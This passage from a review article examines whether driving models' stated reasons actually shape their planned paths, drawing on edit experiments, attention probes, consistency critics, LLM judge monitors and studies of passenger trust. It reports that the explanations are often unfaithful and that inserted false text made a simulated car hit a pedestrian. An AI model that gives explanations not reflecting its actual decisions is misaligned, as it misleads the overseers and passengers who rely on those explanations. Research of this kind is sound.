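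Song and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on different parts of the data and tested each version on 14 types of scene. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the simulated car follows its own plans, but the other vehicles don't react to it. The table gives scores out of 100 for a three-second horizon.

| Inputs and reasoning | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
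|---|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images and priors | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| Priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images and reasoning, priors without past motion | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.1% |
| Images and reasoning, no priors | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

The version with neither images nor reasons planned as well as the full version, partly because of how the test works. Over three seconds, carrying on as before is usually close to what the human driver did, so a model can score well without seeing the road, and reasoning has little chance to help. Song and colleagues themselves attribute the good scores partly to weak benchmarks. The steep fall without the priors is also weaker evidence against the model than it seems. The images appear to show a single moment, which doesn't reveal the car's speed, and any planner would do badly without that information.

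Another limit of these comparisons is that each row is a separately trained model. A model that never learned to write reasons may have found some other way to plan, so its good score doesn't prove that the reasoning model ignores its own text. Song and colleagues therefore also intervened on one fixed model. They replaced its stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, then let it go on to plan the path. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. If the path had often followed the new decision, the scores should have fallen much further. This is better evidence than the table, although a score is only an indirect measure of how much the paths changed.

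They also measured attention, which is how heavily a transformer weights each earlier token as it writes a new one. While the model wrote its path, the final layer gave 27% of its attention to the priors, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. In the early and middle layers, the reasoning got more attention than the priors. Song and colleagues conclude that planning relies "almost exclusively" on the priors, which is too strong a claim for these figures. Attention also shows only where information could have come from, since the model might attend to a sentence without that sentence changing the path.

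Their probe is more informative. It adds a false sideways speed, a fraction δ of the car's forward speed v, to the priors and leaves the images alone. If T is the time covered by the plan, the false speed would carry the car δvT to the side, so they calculate

relative response = distance the endpoint moves / δvT.

A relative response of 1 means the endpoint moves as far as the false speed would carry the car. With δ = 0.02 the endpoint moved 0.55 m, a response of 1.00. With δ = 0.10 it moved 5.89 m, a response of 2.17, which is more than twice as far as the false speed would carry the car. GPT-4o, which Song and colleagues did not train for driving, had a response of 1.35.

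A second version of the probe mirrored the car's past sideways motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre reversed, but the stated reason still supported the original direction. This contradiction appeared in every sample inspected. The path followed an input that the stated reason didn't reflect, which would be hard to explain if the reason had produced the path.

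### Editing a model's own reasons

Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, carried out a more thorough test of fixed models. A model first writes its reason and plans a path. The researchers edit the reason, put it in place of the original, and have the model plan again from the same images and the same random starting values. Even a harmless rewording can disturb the path a little, so they subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

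effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path),

where D is the average distance between two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect is 0.6 m. D has no direction, though. A paraphrase that moved the path half a metre to the left and an edit that moved it half a metre to the right would give an effect of zero, so the formula can miss some influence of meaning.

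Two of the five edits remove the meaning. "Delete" removes the text, and "filler" replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens. The other three change the decision. "Swap" inserts a decision from another scene, "mistake" has a language model rewrite the decision (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), and "negate" negates it with a fixed template. The table shows each edit's effect as a share of the change that blanking the cameras caused in the same model.

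| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 19.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Filler | 16.6% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Swap | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Mistake | 8.3% | −0.7% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Negate | 0.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |

AutoVLA and ORION, two models from other research groups, reacted more to the presence of text than to its meaning. AutoVLA did the same on a second dataset. ORION's planner receives a compressed summary of the language model's processing rather than the words themselves, which may be why contradicting the decision made so little difference.

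Nguyen and colleagues at Uber took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The text shortened ORION's planned path at 82% of the steps, by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order had almost the same effect. Repeating only the word "depicts" shortened the path at 90% of the steps and by nearly twice as much. So ORION's text can affect its driving, but not through what the text means.

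Yet in many of the tests, ORION's stated intentions matched its actions better than either Alpamayo model's did, probably because its text and planner were responding to the same images. Checking only for agreement would have wrongly identified ORION as the model whose text affects the planned path.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its stated reason. The three content edits moved its path by 0.48 to 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did, or 14% to 19% of the 3.28 m shift caused by blanking the cameras. Deleting the text had almost no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. The model seems able to reach much the same plan from the images alone, but a wrong reason can change that plan.

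Whether the coupling is weak, as Manalu and colleagues describe it, depends on what the path's movement is compared with. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and it isn't obvious that a different sentence should move the path as far. For Alpamayo 1.5, "mistake" moved the endpoint by 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did. If the new text said "nudge right" instead of "nudge left", 2.1 m could be most of the movement required. If it said "keep going" instead of "stop", following it fully at 10 m/s would move the endpoint by tens of metres. An average over all the scenes mixes these cases. It would be better to compare the movement with how far the path would have to move to carry out the new instruction.

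Nguyen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the same model, calling its text "strongly causal". While Alpamayo 1.5 drove along an empty road in the CARLA simulator, they inserted a text about a car ahead at every step. This shortened a single plan by only 0.39 m over two seconds, no more than the effects Manalu and colleagues call weak. But each new plan started from a lower speed, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20 m less than it otherwise would have. The two results are compatible because small changes to single plans can add up to a large change in driving.

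The simulated images may also have exaggerated the effect. Both Alpamayo models learned from real video, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that unfamiliar images probably made the model rely more on its text. In the same simulator, they inserted the claim that the road was clear when a pedestrian stood near the kerb. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, but stopped every time without the inserted claim. The false claim had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The stated reason is more faithful when the path follows it, but a mistake in the reason can then cause a crash.

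Manalu and colleagues also edited the scene. They erased an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections, then ran the model again on the edited video. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the new reasons treated the erased object as still there, which is good evidence that the stated reasons respond to the images. However, the planned path didn't always follow the new reason. In one example, the text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but the path stayed nearly the same. They don't report how often this happened.

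### A small nudge on a bend

They also checked the models' unedited output. Whenever it included a statement about going left or right, they looked at which side of the starting direction the path ended on. The path matched the statement in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo 1. Both Alpamayo results are no better than chance.

An endpoint can't reliably show a small movement within a lane, because the road may bend. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows a case from Alpamayo 1.5 in which the stated plan is to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The path ends 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading, which the endpoint test would count as a contradiction. But the lane curves to the right, and within it the car moves 1.5 m to the left, from 0.96 m right of centre to 0.54 m left of centre.

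Even a bend that most drivers would hardly notice is enough to hide the nudge. A car at 10 m/s covers 64 m during a 6.4-second plan. On a bend of radius R, its endpoint shifts sideways by about 64²/2R metres, which is 1.5 m for a radius of 1.4 km. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 m apart at the median, so its statements probably referred mostly to turns and other large movements. The comparison between the models may therefore depend more on which manoeuvres they mention than on how well they follow their text.

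For Alpamayo 1.5, the median endpoints of paths with a stated left nudge and those with a stated right nudge differed by only 0.01 m. Bends in the road don't fully explain this. If they go left about as often as right, they should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and the "left" paths should still end somewhat further left. Some of the cars may have passed the obstacle and returned to the middle of the lane before the plan ended. Measuring the largest sideways movement relative to the lane would show whether this happened.

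Yu and colleagues did use the lane, along with the full video, to judge 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5. They first set aside 50 unreliable texts, usually because they described something that wasn't in the scene. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the other 100 pairs, but not in the remaining 26. This is much better than 71 out of 155, but the sample includes easy statements such as "keep lane", and one annotator made most of the judgements.

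### Obstacles that the model registers but doesn't avoid

A car may fail to brake for an obstacle because its model hasn't registered the obstacle, can't plan a stop, or has the information but doesn't use it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations for Alpamayo 1.5 in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, without changing the model's weights.

They used CARLA to create 144 scenes with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead, and the same scenes without it. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the space it occupied. At six further sites, 65.0% did. A car might correct a bad plan as it gets closer, so they also let the model drive and replan in reconstructions of real scenes. Placing a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead raised front collisions from about one run in four to about four in five. Gentle braking, at no more than 1.4 m/s², would have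 been enough to stop.

To test whether the model had detected the obstacle, Cercola and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers the model computes from its images. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly 99.8% of the time. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m away, the model planned paths that ran into it. The information was available, but the planner may not have used it, since a classifier can pick out patterns that the rest of the model doesn't use.

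They next removed or replaced inputs in 120 clips of real driving. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned movement along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping in a reason from another clip had the smallest effect. As with DriveMind, some of the gap is unavoidable, because a planner without the car's speed will miscalculate the distance it covers in any scene. The small effect of swapping the reason is more informative, though reasons from two uneventful clips may have called for much the same driving.

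In 273 recorded scenes, the distance the model planned to travel rose with the car's speed (a correlation of 0.65) but had no relation to the distance of the obstacle (0.01). These results are weaker than they first appear, because most of the obstacles were vehicles parked at the kerb and the car had no need to brake for them. A careful human driver might show the same pattern.

In the other test, they turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, while the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. In most plans at that range, the car already braked almost to a standstill, so the small change is weak evidence that the stated reason has no influence on the path. Repeating the test with the vehicle 20 or 30 m ahead would leave more room for the planned distance to change.

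The collisions are also hard to reconcile with the trials by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the same model always stopped for a stationary car when they did not alter its text. They ran only four trials per condition, with no other traffic, and the model had room to brake gradually. Cercola and colleagues' replanning runs also allowed gradual braking, so this can't fully explain the different results. How often Alpamayo 1.5 fails to brake evidently depends on details of the set-up that neither team has isolated.

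### Attempted remedies

Cercola and colleagues still had to show that the planner was able to stop. Alpamayo 1.5 builds its path by refining random values in small steps, and they added a correction to each step:

new path = old path + model's own step − η × gradient of E.

E is a penalty that grows as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point, and η sets the strength of the correction. When the correction used the obstacle's exact position and size, the share of paths that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. The remaining failures at the original sites all had an obstacle 8 m away, where a car or truck left too little room to stop. In 24 replanning runs where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle ahead, collisions fell from 13 to none. The planner could therefore produce a safe stop.

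A car on the road has no such exact measurements, so they also estimated the obstacle's position from the model's own image processing. The best version reduced failures at the new sites to 11.7%, but the improvement did not extend to the reconstructed scenes. Even after retraining on those scenes, the detector had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead normally. The stated reason also helped little as a trigger. Adding it to the better detector caught 0.9 percentage points more hazards but raised false activations by 16.7 points.

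This correction could make a car safer without making its explanations more faithful. The obstacle now affects the path through a separate calculation, but the sentence "stopping for the vehicle ahead" has no more influence on the braking than before. Making the path depend on the text is a different aim, and most attempts at it change how the model is trained.

Song and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, but their reasoning model's open-loop score barely changed, going from 92.6 to 92.3. A version trained this way with no fine-tuning beforehand scored 77.8, while its counterpart without the priors scored only 27.8. The training rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct format, but not whether the path followed the reasoning, so we can infer little from this failure about rewards that do depend on it.

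NVIDIA rewarded agreement between text and action when training Alpamayo, and version 1.5 responds to edited text more consistently than version 1. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in version 1. Manalu and colleagues say the two versions differ only in their later training, but Nguyen and colleagues also mention a stronger base model and more data. The reward may have helped, but nobody has isolated its effect.

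Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, extended the reward to the steps of the reasoning. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check five links, including whether the scene supports the description, whether the description supports the reason, and whether the path follows the reason. They used Pinocchio to train a planner, which they tested on about 20,000 scenes in Germany. The table shows how often all five links held.

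| Training | All links consistent | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Rewards for path and similarity to reference reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Rewards for path and Pinocchio's checks | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio beats the next best method by about four percentage points, with a small loss of accuracy. Google's Gemini produced Pinocchio's training labels and also evaluated the final results, so some of that advantage may come from Pinocchio learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

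Foutter and colleagues then used image editing to insert hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner gave both an appropriate reason and a matching path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They report this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to only about five scenes and three.

They also state that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A planner could compute its path from the images, separately write a perfectly matching account, and still get a perfect Pinocchio score. One of their comparison methods did use swapped reasons during training. It hardly improved consistency (43.9%), but that score couldn't show whether the path had come to depend more on the text.

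Yu and colleagues leave the driving model unchanged and check its output while it drives. A second AI model, the judge, compares the stated reason with the planned path and raises an alarm if they disagree. When the judge received only the path's coordinates, it often mistook bends in the road for manoeuvres. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, coordinates alone led to 18 of the 26 mismatches being caught and 15 false alarms. When it also received the car's position relative to the lane, it caught 21 mismatches and raised four false alarms.

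Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and this version flagged seven of them, along with 18 that were safe. The check can be useful even if the text doesn't cause the path, because if the two disagree, at least one is wrong. It can't catch a dangerous plan that matches its description.

### A test for LC-LLM

These experiments all examine a car's plan for itself. Testing a forecast about another vehicle needs a different design, at least for LC-LLM. Its thought ends by naming a behaviour that already implies the class, so editing that line would mostly test whether the model copies it. A better experiment would test whether the named behaviour depends on the features listed in the thought.

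When LC-LLM names the behaviour, its input contains both the list of features and the original description of the scene, and it could be using either. The researcher therefore needs to change them separately and let the model continue from there. For a slow truck ahead, this gives four combinations. LC-LLM assigns a probability to any text, so the researcher can calculate the probability of each of the eight behaviours and add up the three that mean "left". This would reveal small effects that don't change the final forecast, and it avoids judging paths on a bend. The probabilities below are invented to show two possible outcomes.

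| Truck in the scene description | Truck in the list of features | "Left" if the model uses its list | "Left" if the model ignores its list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Listed as slow | 90% | 90% |
| Slow | Not listed | 35% | 88% |
| As fast as the target | Listed as slow | 85% | 32% |
| As fast as the target | Not listed | 30% | 30% |

The two models make the same forecasts when the list matches the scene, as it does in ordinary use and in the first and last rows. Their forecasts differ only when the researcher makes the list and the scene disagree. Removing the truck from the list lowers the probability of "left" by 55 points in one model and by two in the other, so only the first model's reason contributes to its forecast.

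The mismatched rows are also the design's weak point. LC-LLM's labelling program always listed the features that met its rules, so no training example had a slow truck in the scene but not in the thought. The model's output on such an input might not reflect how it normally works.

Testing scenes close to one of the program's thresholds would reduce this problem. The program lists sideways speed as a feature only when it is above 1.5 km/h, so a vehicle drifting at 1.6 km/h gets the feature and one drifting at 1.4 km/h doesn't, though they move almost identically. A researcher could raise the speed in small steps and look for a jump in the probability of "left" when the feature appears. If deleting the feature removed the jump, the written line was probably contributing to it.

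The test also needs controls. Listing the same features in a different order would measure sensitivity to wording, and shuffling the words would show whether meaning has as little effect on LC-LLM's output as on ORION's. The researcher should leave out the feature that the target is a truck, since it already gives away the class. The most useful scenes are those three to four seconds before a lane change, when the forecast is less certain, and those in which a driver stayed behind a slow vehicle. Only one scene should come from each lane change.

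A second test would look for influences that the thought leaves out, such as the fast car behind on the left in Peng and colleagues' worked example. A researcher could delete that car from the scene description and run LC-LLM again from the beginning. If the list of features stayed identical but the probability of "left" or the timing of the path changed, the model must have used information that its stated reason omits.

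LC-LLM writes its on-request explanations after the forecast, so editing them can't change it. To test these explanations, the researcher could delete each neighbouring vehicle from the scene in turn and record how much the forecast changes. If the explanations are faithful, deleting a vehicle they mention should usually change the forecast more than deleting one they don't, even when both are equally close to the target vehicle.

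## Do explanations help passengers and drivers?

Editing a model's stated reason can show whether the reason affected the output, but not whether hearing it helps anyone in the car. Researchers have mostly used driving simulators and videos to study whether explanations help, and the car in these studies nearly always explains its own driving.

### What the car is doing, or why

In an early experiment reported in *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12 km course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. They drove themselves, but the car braked automatically for sudden obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another why ("Obstacle ahead") and a third both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). A fourth group heard no message.

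Drivers who heard only the action ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the action and the reason. This is a large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations, but each group had just 16 people and only this one of the six driving measures showed a significant effect. Among drivers who were not told the action, adding the reason made no difference. The reason therefore seems to have offset the harm of hearing only "Car is braking", without improving on no message at all. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only the action made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully.

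They also report that the full message made drivers anxious, but the evidence is shaky. They say a higher score means more positive feelings, yet the printed score is higher for the full message (15.57) than for the messages without the action (11.75). Their test statistic also corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, not the stated "less than 0.001". The result for attitudes to the car is clearer. Drivers who heard a reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable (24.3 against 21.4, apparently out of 40).

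The alerts always announced real obstacles, so the experiment could not show what drivers would do with a wrong one.

### Good driving with wrong reasons

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong explanations with 232 people in the United States, who watched simulated drives online. Each scene came in three versions with identical, faultless driving. In the first, the car's explanation was correct, for example "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In the second, it gave the right action but the wrong reason, calling the pedestrian a cyclist. In the third, it also gave the wrong action, saying that the car was merging right when it was only slowing down.

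| Rating (0 to 10, except the last row) | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

When the explanation called a pedestrian a cyclist, viewers' confidence in the car's driving was about a point and a half lower, or a little over half a standard deviation, although they could see that it drove just as well. The design probably enlarged this effect, because each person saw every scene in all three versions, which draws attention to the one thing that changes. Every version included explanations, so the results don't show that a correct explanation is better than none. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles was about the same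 after all the videos as before.

Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the car stated a wrong action that would have caused a crash if carried out. People were also less comfortable relying on the car in scenes they rated as more harmful, but a wrong reason reduced their comfort less in those scenes. Each extra point of harm shrank this reduction by 0.43 points, while each extra point of driving difficulty enlarged it by 0.26.

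Low comfort in dangerous scenes probably doesn't explain the effect. If comfort simply had little further to fall, the effect should have been at least as strong when the action was wrong as well, since comfort was lowest there, but Kaufman and colleagues found no such effect. Harmful scenes also tended to be difficult (a correlation of 0.69), and with only 24 scenes it is hard to separate harm from difficulty. The evidence that confidence falls is much stronger than the evidence on how the fall varies with the scene.

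Whether the viewers were wrong to lose confidence depends on how the explanation is connected to the driving. If the car misidentified a pedestrian as a cyclist and its planner used the same information, some caution is sensible, because a cyclist moves differently. If a separate text generator made the mistake, the viewers lost confidence in good driving because of a faulty explanation. The driving model ORION hardly responds to the meaning of its own text, while Alpamayo 1.5 does to some extent, so the same reaction could be a mistake in one car and reasonable in another. A passenger can't tell which kind of car it is. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the quality of the explanation and the quality of the driving, but warn that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

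### Vague wording hides errors

A developer could avoid this loss of confidence by making explanations less specific. "Stopping because of a road user" is correct whether the road user is a pedestrian or a cyclist. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested vague and specific explanations on 39 people, who each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride the car used only general terms, such as "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van and "traffic sign" for a traffic light of any colour. On the other two rides the explanations were specific, but 1 of 22 was wrong on the first and 12 of 24 on the second because the simulated cameras had misidentified something. None of the errors affected the driving.

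| Average rating (1 to 7) | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt about the same with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right. The paper's summary links vague explanations to lower feelings of safety, but the difference was 0.04 points and not significant. Anxiety rose clearly on the ride where half of the specific explanations were wrong. Passengers wanted to take over significantly more on that ride than on the one with vague explanations, but not significantly more than on the one with a single error.

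The vague ride had no defined error rate and didn't need one, because passengers hear "vehicle ahead on my lane" whether the cameras are right 95% of the time or half the time. Their feelings therefore can't reflect the difference. Vague wording keeps passengers calm by withholding information that might justify concern. That may be what passengers want for the harmless errors in this study, such as mistaking a car for a van, but the same wording would also hide a fault that was about to cause a crash.

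*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) is a shorter account that leaves out the ride with 50% errors. The number of participants, their ages and the average ranks for perceived safety match those in the later paper, so it probably reports the same experiment and is not independent confirmation. The researchers included no ride without explanations because earlier studies had already shown benefits from explanations, even from placebo explanations that convey nothing useful. If such explanations can make people feel better, feeling better is poor evidence that they have learned anything about the car.

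### Explanations written by a language model

Studies of explanations written by language models are recent and mostly small. In *What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 spoke to passengers in a simulated car. It stayed silent during routine driving, announced turns, and gave a reason only during sudden events ("Pedestrian ahead, stop and wait"). Twenty volunteers first rode without the system, then rode with it at least a day later, when they also had a map and an overhead view of the traffic.

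The share of participants who did not trust automated cars fell from 47.4% to 14.2%. The study had no control group, so people may have become more trusting simply because it was their second visit, and the effect of the voice cannot be separated from that of the map. Luo and colleagues report 19 valid participants, but the later percentages fit 14 people. If the other five were missing from the second survey and all distrusted the car, the share would have been 37%. The volunteers were already comfortable with automated driving, and the study did not test wrong explanations.

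*Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) measured trust among 45 experienced drivers before and after they read a language model's answers about difficult road scenes. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception* (2025), 270 people watched videos with a rational explanation, an emotional one or none, and rated their trust, satisfaction and intention to use such a car. Some of the videos showed lane changes. A person can give high ratings on all three measures and still fail to notice when the car is wrong.

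### Forecasts about other vehicles

There appears to be no study in which people hear a reason for a forecast about another vehicle, such as "the car ahead may pull out because the truck is slow". LC-LLM and the Alcalá systems produce this kind of sentence, so the argument that they would be useful to drivers relies on an analogy with cars that explain their own actions.

The most closely related studies use graphics. The interface in *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (2021) puts a red arrow beside another vehicle when its probability of changing lanes passes a threshold, but gives no reason. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) used a video of real traffic and drew other vehicles' probable paths for the next three seconds on the road. The lines ranged in colour from blue for certain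 forecasts to red for uncertain ones. The 238 viewers saw these lines, the car's own planned path, both or neither.

Showing the car's own path raised trust from 3.41 to 3.71, about 0.3 standard deviations. Showing the forecasts for other vehicles had no significant effect on trust, mental workload or situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is around them and what will happen next. It also didn't change how well people thought the car could predict other vehicles. According to the paper's summary, the forecasts also improved perceived safety, but according to its analysis, the differences in safety were not significant.

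The forecasts did raise viewers' ratings of the car's steering, from 5.51 to 5.93 out of 7, and of its braking and acceleration, from 5.24 to 5.67. All four groups watched the same drive, with a human at the wheel because the researchers needed the car's computing power for recording. As in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, people rated the same driving differently depending on what the car communicated.

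### Trust at the right moments

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes the aim of research on people and automation as appropriate reliance rather than trust itself. People should rely on a system when it is right and stop when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes them more trusting helps them rely on the system when it is right, but also makes them less likely to stop when it is wrong.

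Suppose a car makes 100 decisions that a supervising driver can accept or override, and 80 of them are right. Without explanations, the driver accepts 60% of the right decisions and 30% of the wrong ones. The table compares two hypothetical types of explanation, one that raises both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points and one that helps the driver distinguish right decisions from wrong ones.

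| | Right decisions accepted (of 80) | Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | Good calls by the driver (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 6 | 62 |
| Raises trust equally | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Helps tell them apart | 64 | 2 | 82 |

The explanation that raises trust equally in right and wrong decisions does not protect the driver from the car's errors. The driver accepts ten wrong decisions instead of six, and the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points. But the driver makes more good calls overall, because most of the car's decisions were right. A study that reported only trust or the total number of good calls would make this explanation look like a success. It adds four accepted errors and avoids 16 needless overrides, so it does net harm if accepting an error is more than four times as bad as overriding a correct decision. That is easily the case in traffic, where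 accepting an error could cause a crash and a needless override usually causes only a moment of unnecessary braking.

Showing drivers a car's planned path can raise their trust in the car without clearly helping them take over when it fails. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator. Each experienced six "silent failures", in which the car failed to respond to a hazard and gave no alarm. A windscreen display marked the objects the car had detected, showed its planned path, or did both; some drives had no display. During a failure, the display might leave a pedestrian unmarked or show the path running through them. Drivers who saw only the planned path rated their trust 15.5 points higher than those with no display, and drivers who also saw the detected objects rated it 20.8 points higher. The average trust score was 46. The type of display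 had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over in time.

The study had only 12 drivers per display, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Wang and colleagues also found that marking detected objects improved situation awareness, and that drivers with better awareness took over more successfully, so the displays may have helped indirectly. Some drivers may have trusted the car more because they could see its mistakes on the display. But trust rose even though the car failed in all six test events, and we can infer little from that rise about whether drivers were safer.

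Trust can also fall while safety improves. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Helldin and others, in which bars showed drivers how certain the automation was. Drivers who saw the bars trusted the car less and took control sooner. A lane-change predictor could similarly show its probability, which is missing from an explanation such as "the truck is slow, so the car will overtake".

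Such a sentence could help a driver spot a wrong forecast if it contained an error the driver could check, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. But many wrong forecasts come with explanations that contain no such error. Suppose LC-LLM forecasts that a car will overtake a truck because the truck is slow and the left lane is free, but the car stays behind. The truck is still slow, and the left lane may still be free. A driver who confirms both facts has more reason to believe the wrong forecast. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people often take the mere presence of explanations as a sign of competence instead of weighing each one. In a neuroradiology study it describes, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

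According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually test for appropriate trust by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. For lane-change forecasts, drivers in a simulator could supervise a car that sometimes wrongly predicts what nearby cars will do. Some would get only the forecast, others the forecast with the model's reason, and others the forecast with an empty reason such as "because of the traffic". The model's reasons would be helping if they widened the gap between how often drivers accept right forecasts and how often they accept wrong ones. If the empty reasons widened it just as much, the benefit would not come from the content of the explanation.

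### How much of four seconds a sentence takes

The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes a simulator experiment in which the car explained its plan before acting, explained it afterwards, asked for permission or said nothing. Spoken explanations increased trust only when they came before the action.

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. The table shows how much of a four-second warning is left after the model takes 0.84 seconds, LC-LLM's average, and each message is spoken.

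| Message | Words | Time to hear it | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" | 2 | 0.8 s | 2.4 s |
| "Car ahead may pull out" | 5 | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |
| "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | 7 | 2.8 s | 0.4 s |
| "The car ahead may pull out because the truck is slow" | 11 | 4.4 s | None |
| Average explanation in BDD-X | 13.8 | 5.5 s | None |

Speaking the forecast alone takes half of the four seconds. With the reason added, the other car would cross the line more than a second before the sentence ended. Faster speech helps a little, and a listener can react before the end if the important words come first. But the reason usually comes last, and by then the driver can see the car moving over. Even the seven-word message from Koo and colleagues would have kept playing for almost two seconds after the car began to brake.

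The driver also needs time to respond. In the silent failures, drivers had about ten seconds from the first sign of danger, but on average they took over only 1.1 seconds before the collision point. A spoken reason is more useful for preventing surprise than for getting the driver to intervene, because the ego vehicle can slow down without waiting for anyone to listen. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator study with 64 people, found that an explanatory display did not significantly reduce takeover time.

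Explanations are more practical when drivers have more time. *When There Is No Rush to Take Over* reports an experiment with 32 people in which a request to take over came in three stages: information, a warning and a command. Drivers responded faster and reported less mental workload than with a single request. There is enough time for a staged request before a planned motorway exit, but not when a nearby car changes lanes. In that case there is also no time to ask the driver why the forecast might be wrong, which *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends as one of the safeguards against excessive trust.

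Evidence on workload is mixed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which showing the forecast paths of other road users increased cognitive load, while Colley and colleagues found no effect. Both tested graphics, which people can ignore more easily than a voice.

False alarms would add to the burden that spoken predictions place on the driver. At its test rate of 3.3%, LC-LLM would give false alarms for about two minutes in every hour for each vehicle it tracked, or up to 12 minutes for six neighbours, and each alarm would come with a plausible reason. A system could speak only when the forecast is both confident and likely to affect the ego vehicle's path. This would spare the driver most of the unnecessary messages, but the system would also not explain many of the uncertain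 cases, in which a driver has most reason to pay attention.

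## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

A manufacturer might offer a reason to a regulator as evidence that the car is safe, even if the reason comes too late to help a driver. NVIDIA's product page *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026) advertises a system that builds "safety and explainability" into driving software. Whether explainability adds anything to safety depends on what the manufacturer has to prove.

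### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), engineers have used safety cases for six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive industries. A small part of a safety case for a car that predicts lane changes might look like this.

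| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry motorways in daylight, the car avoids hitting vehicles that cut in from the next lane |
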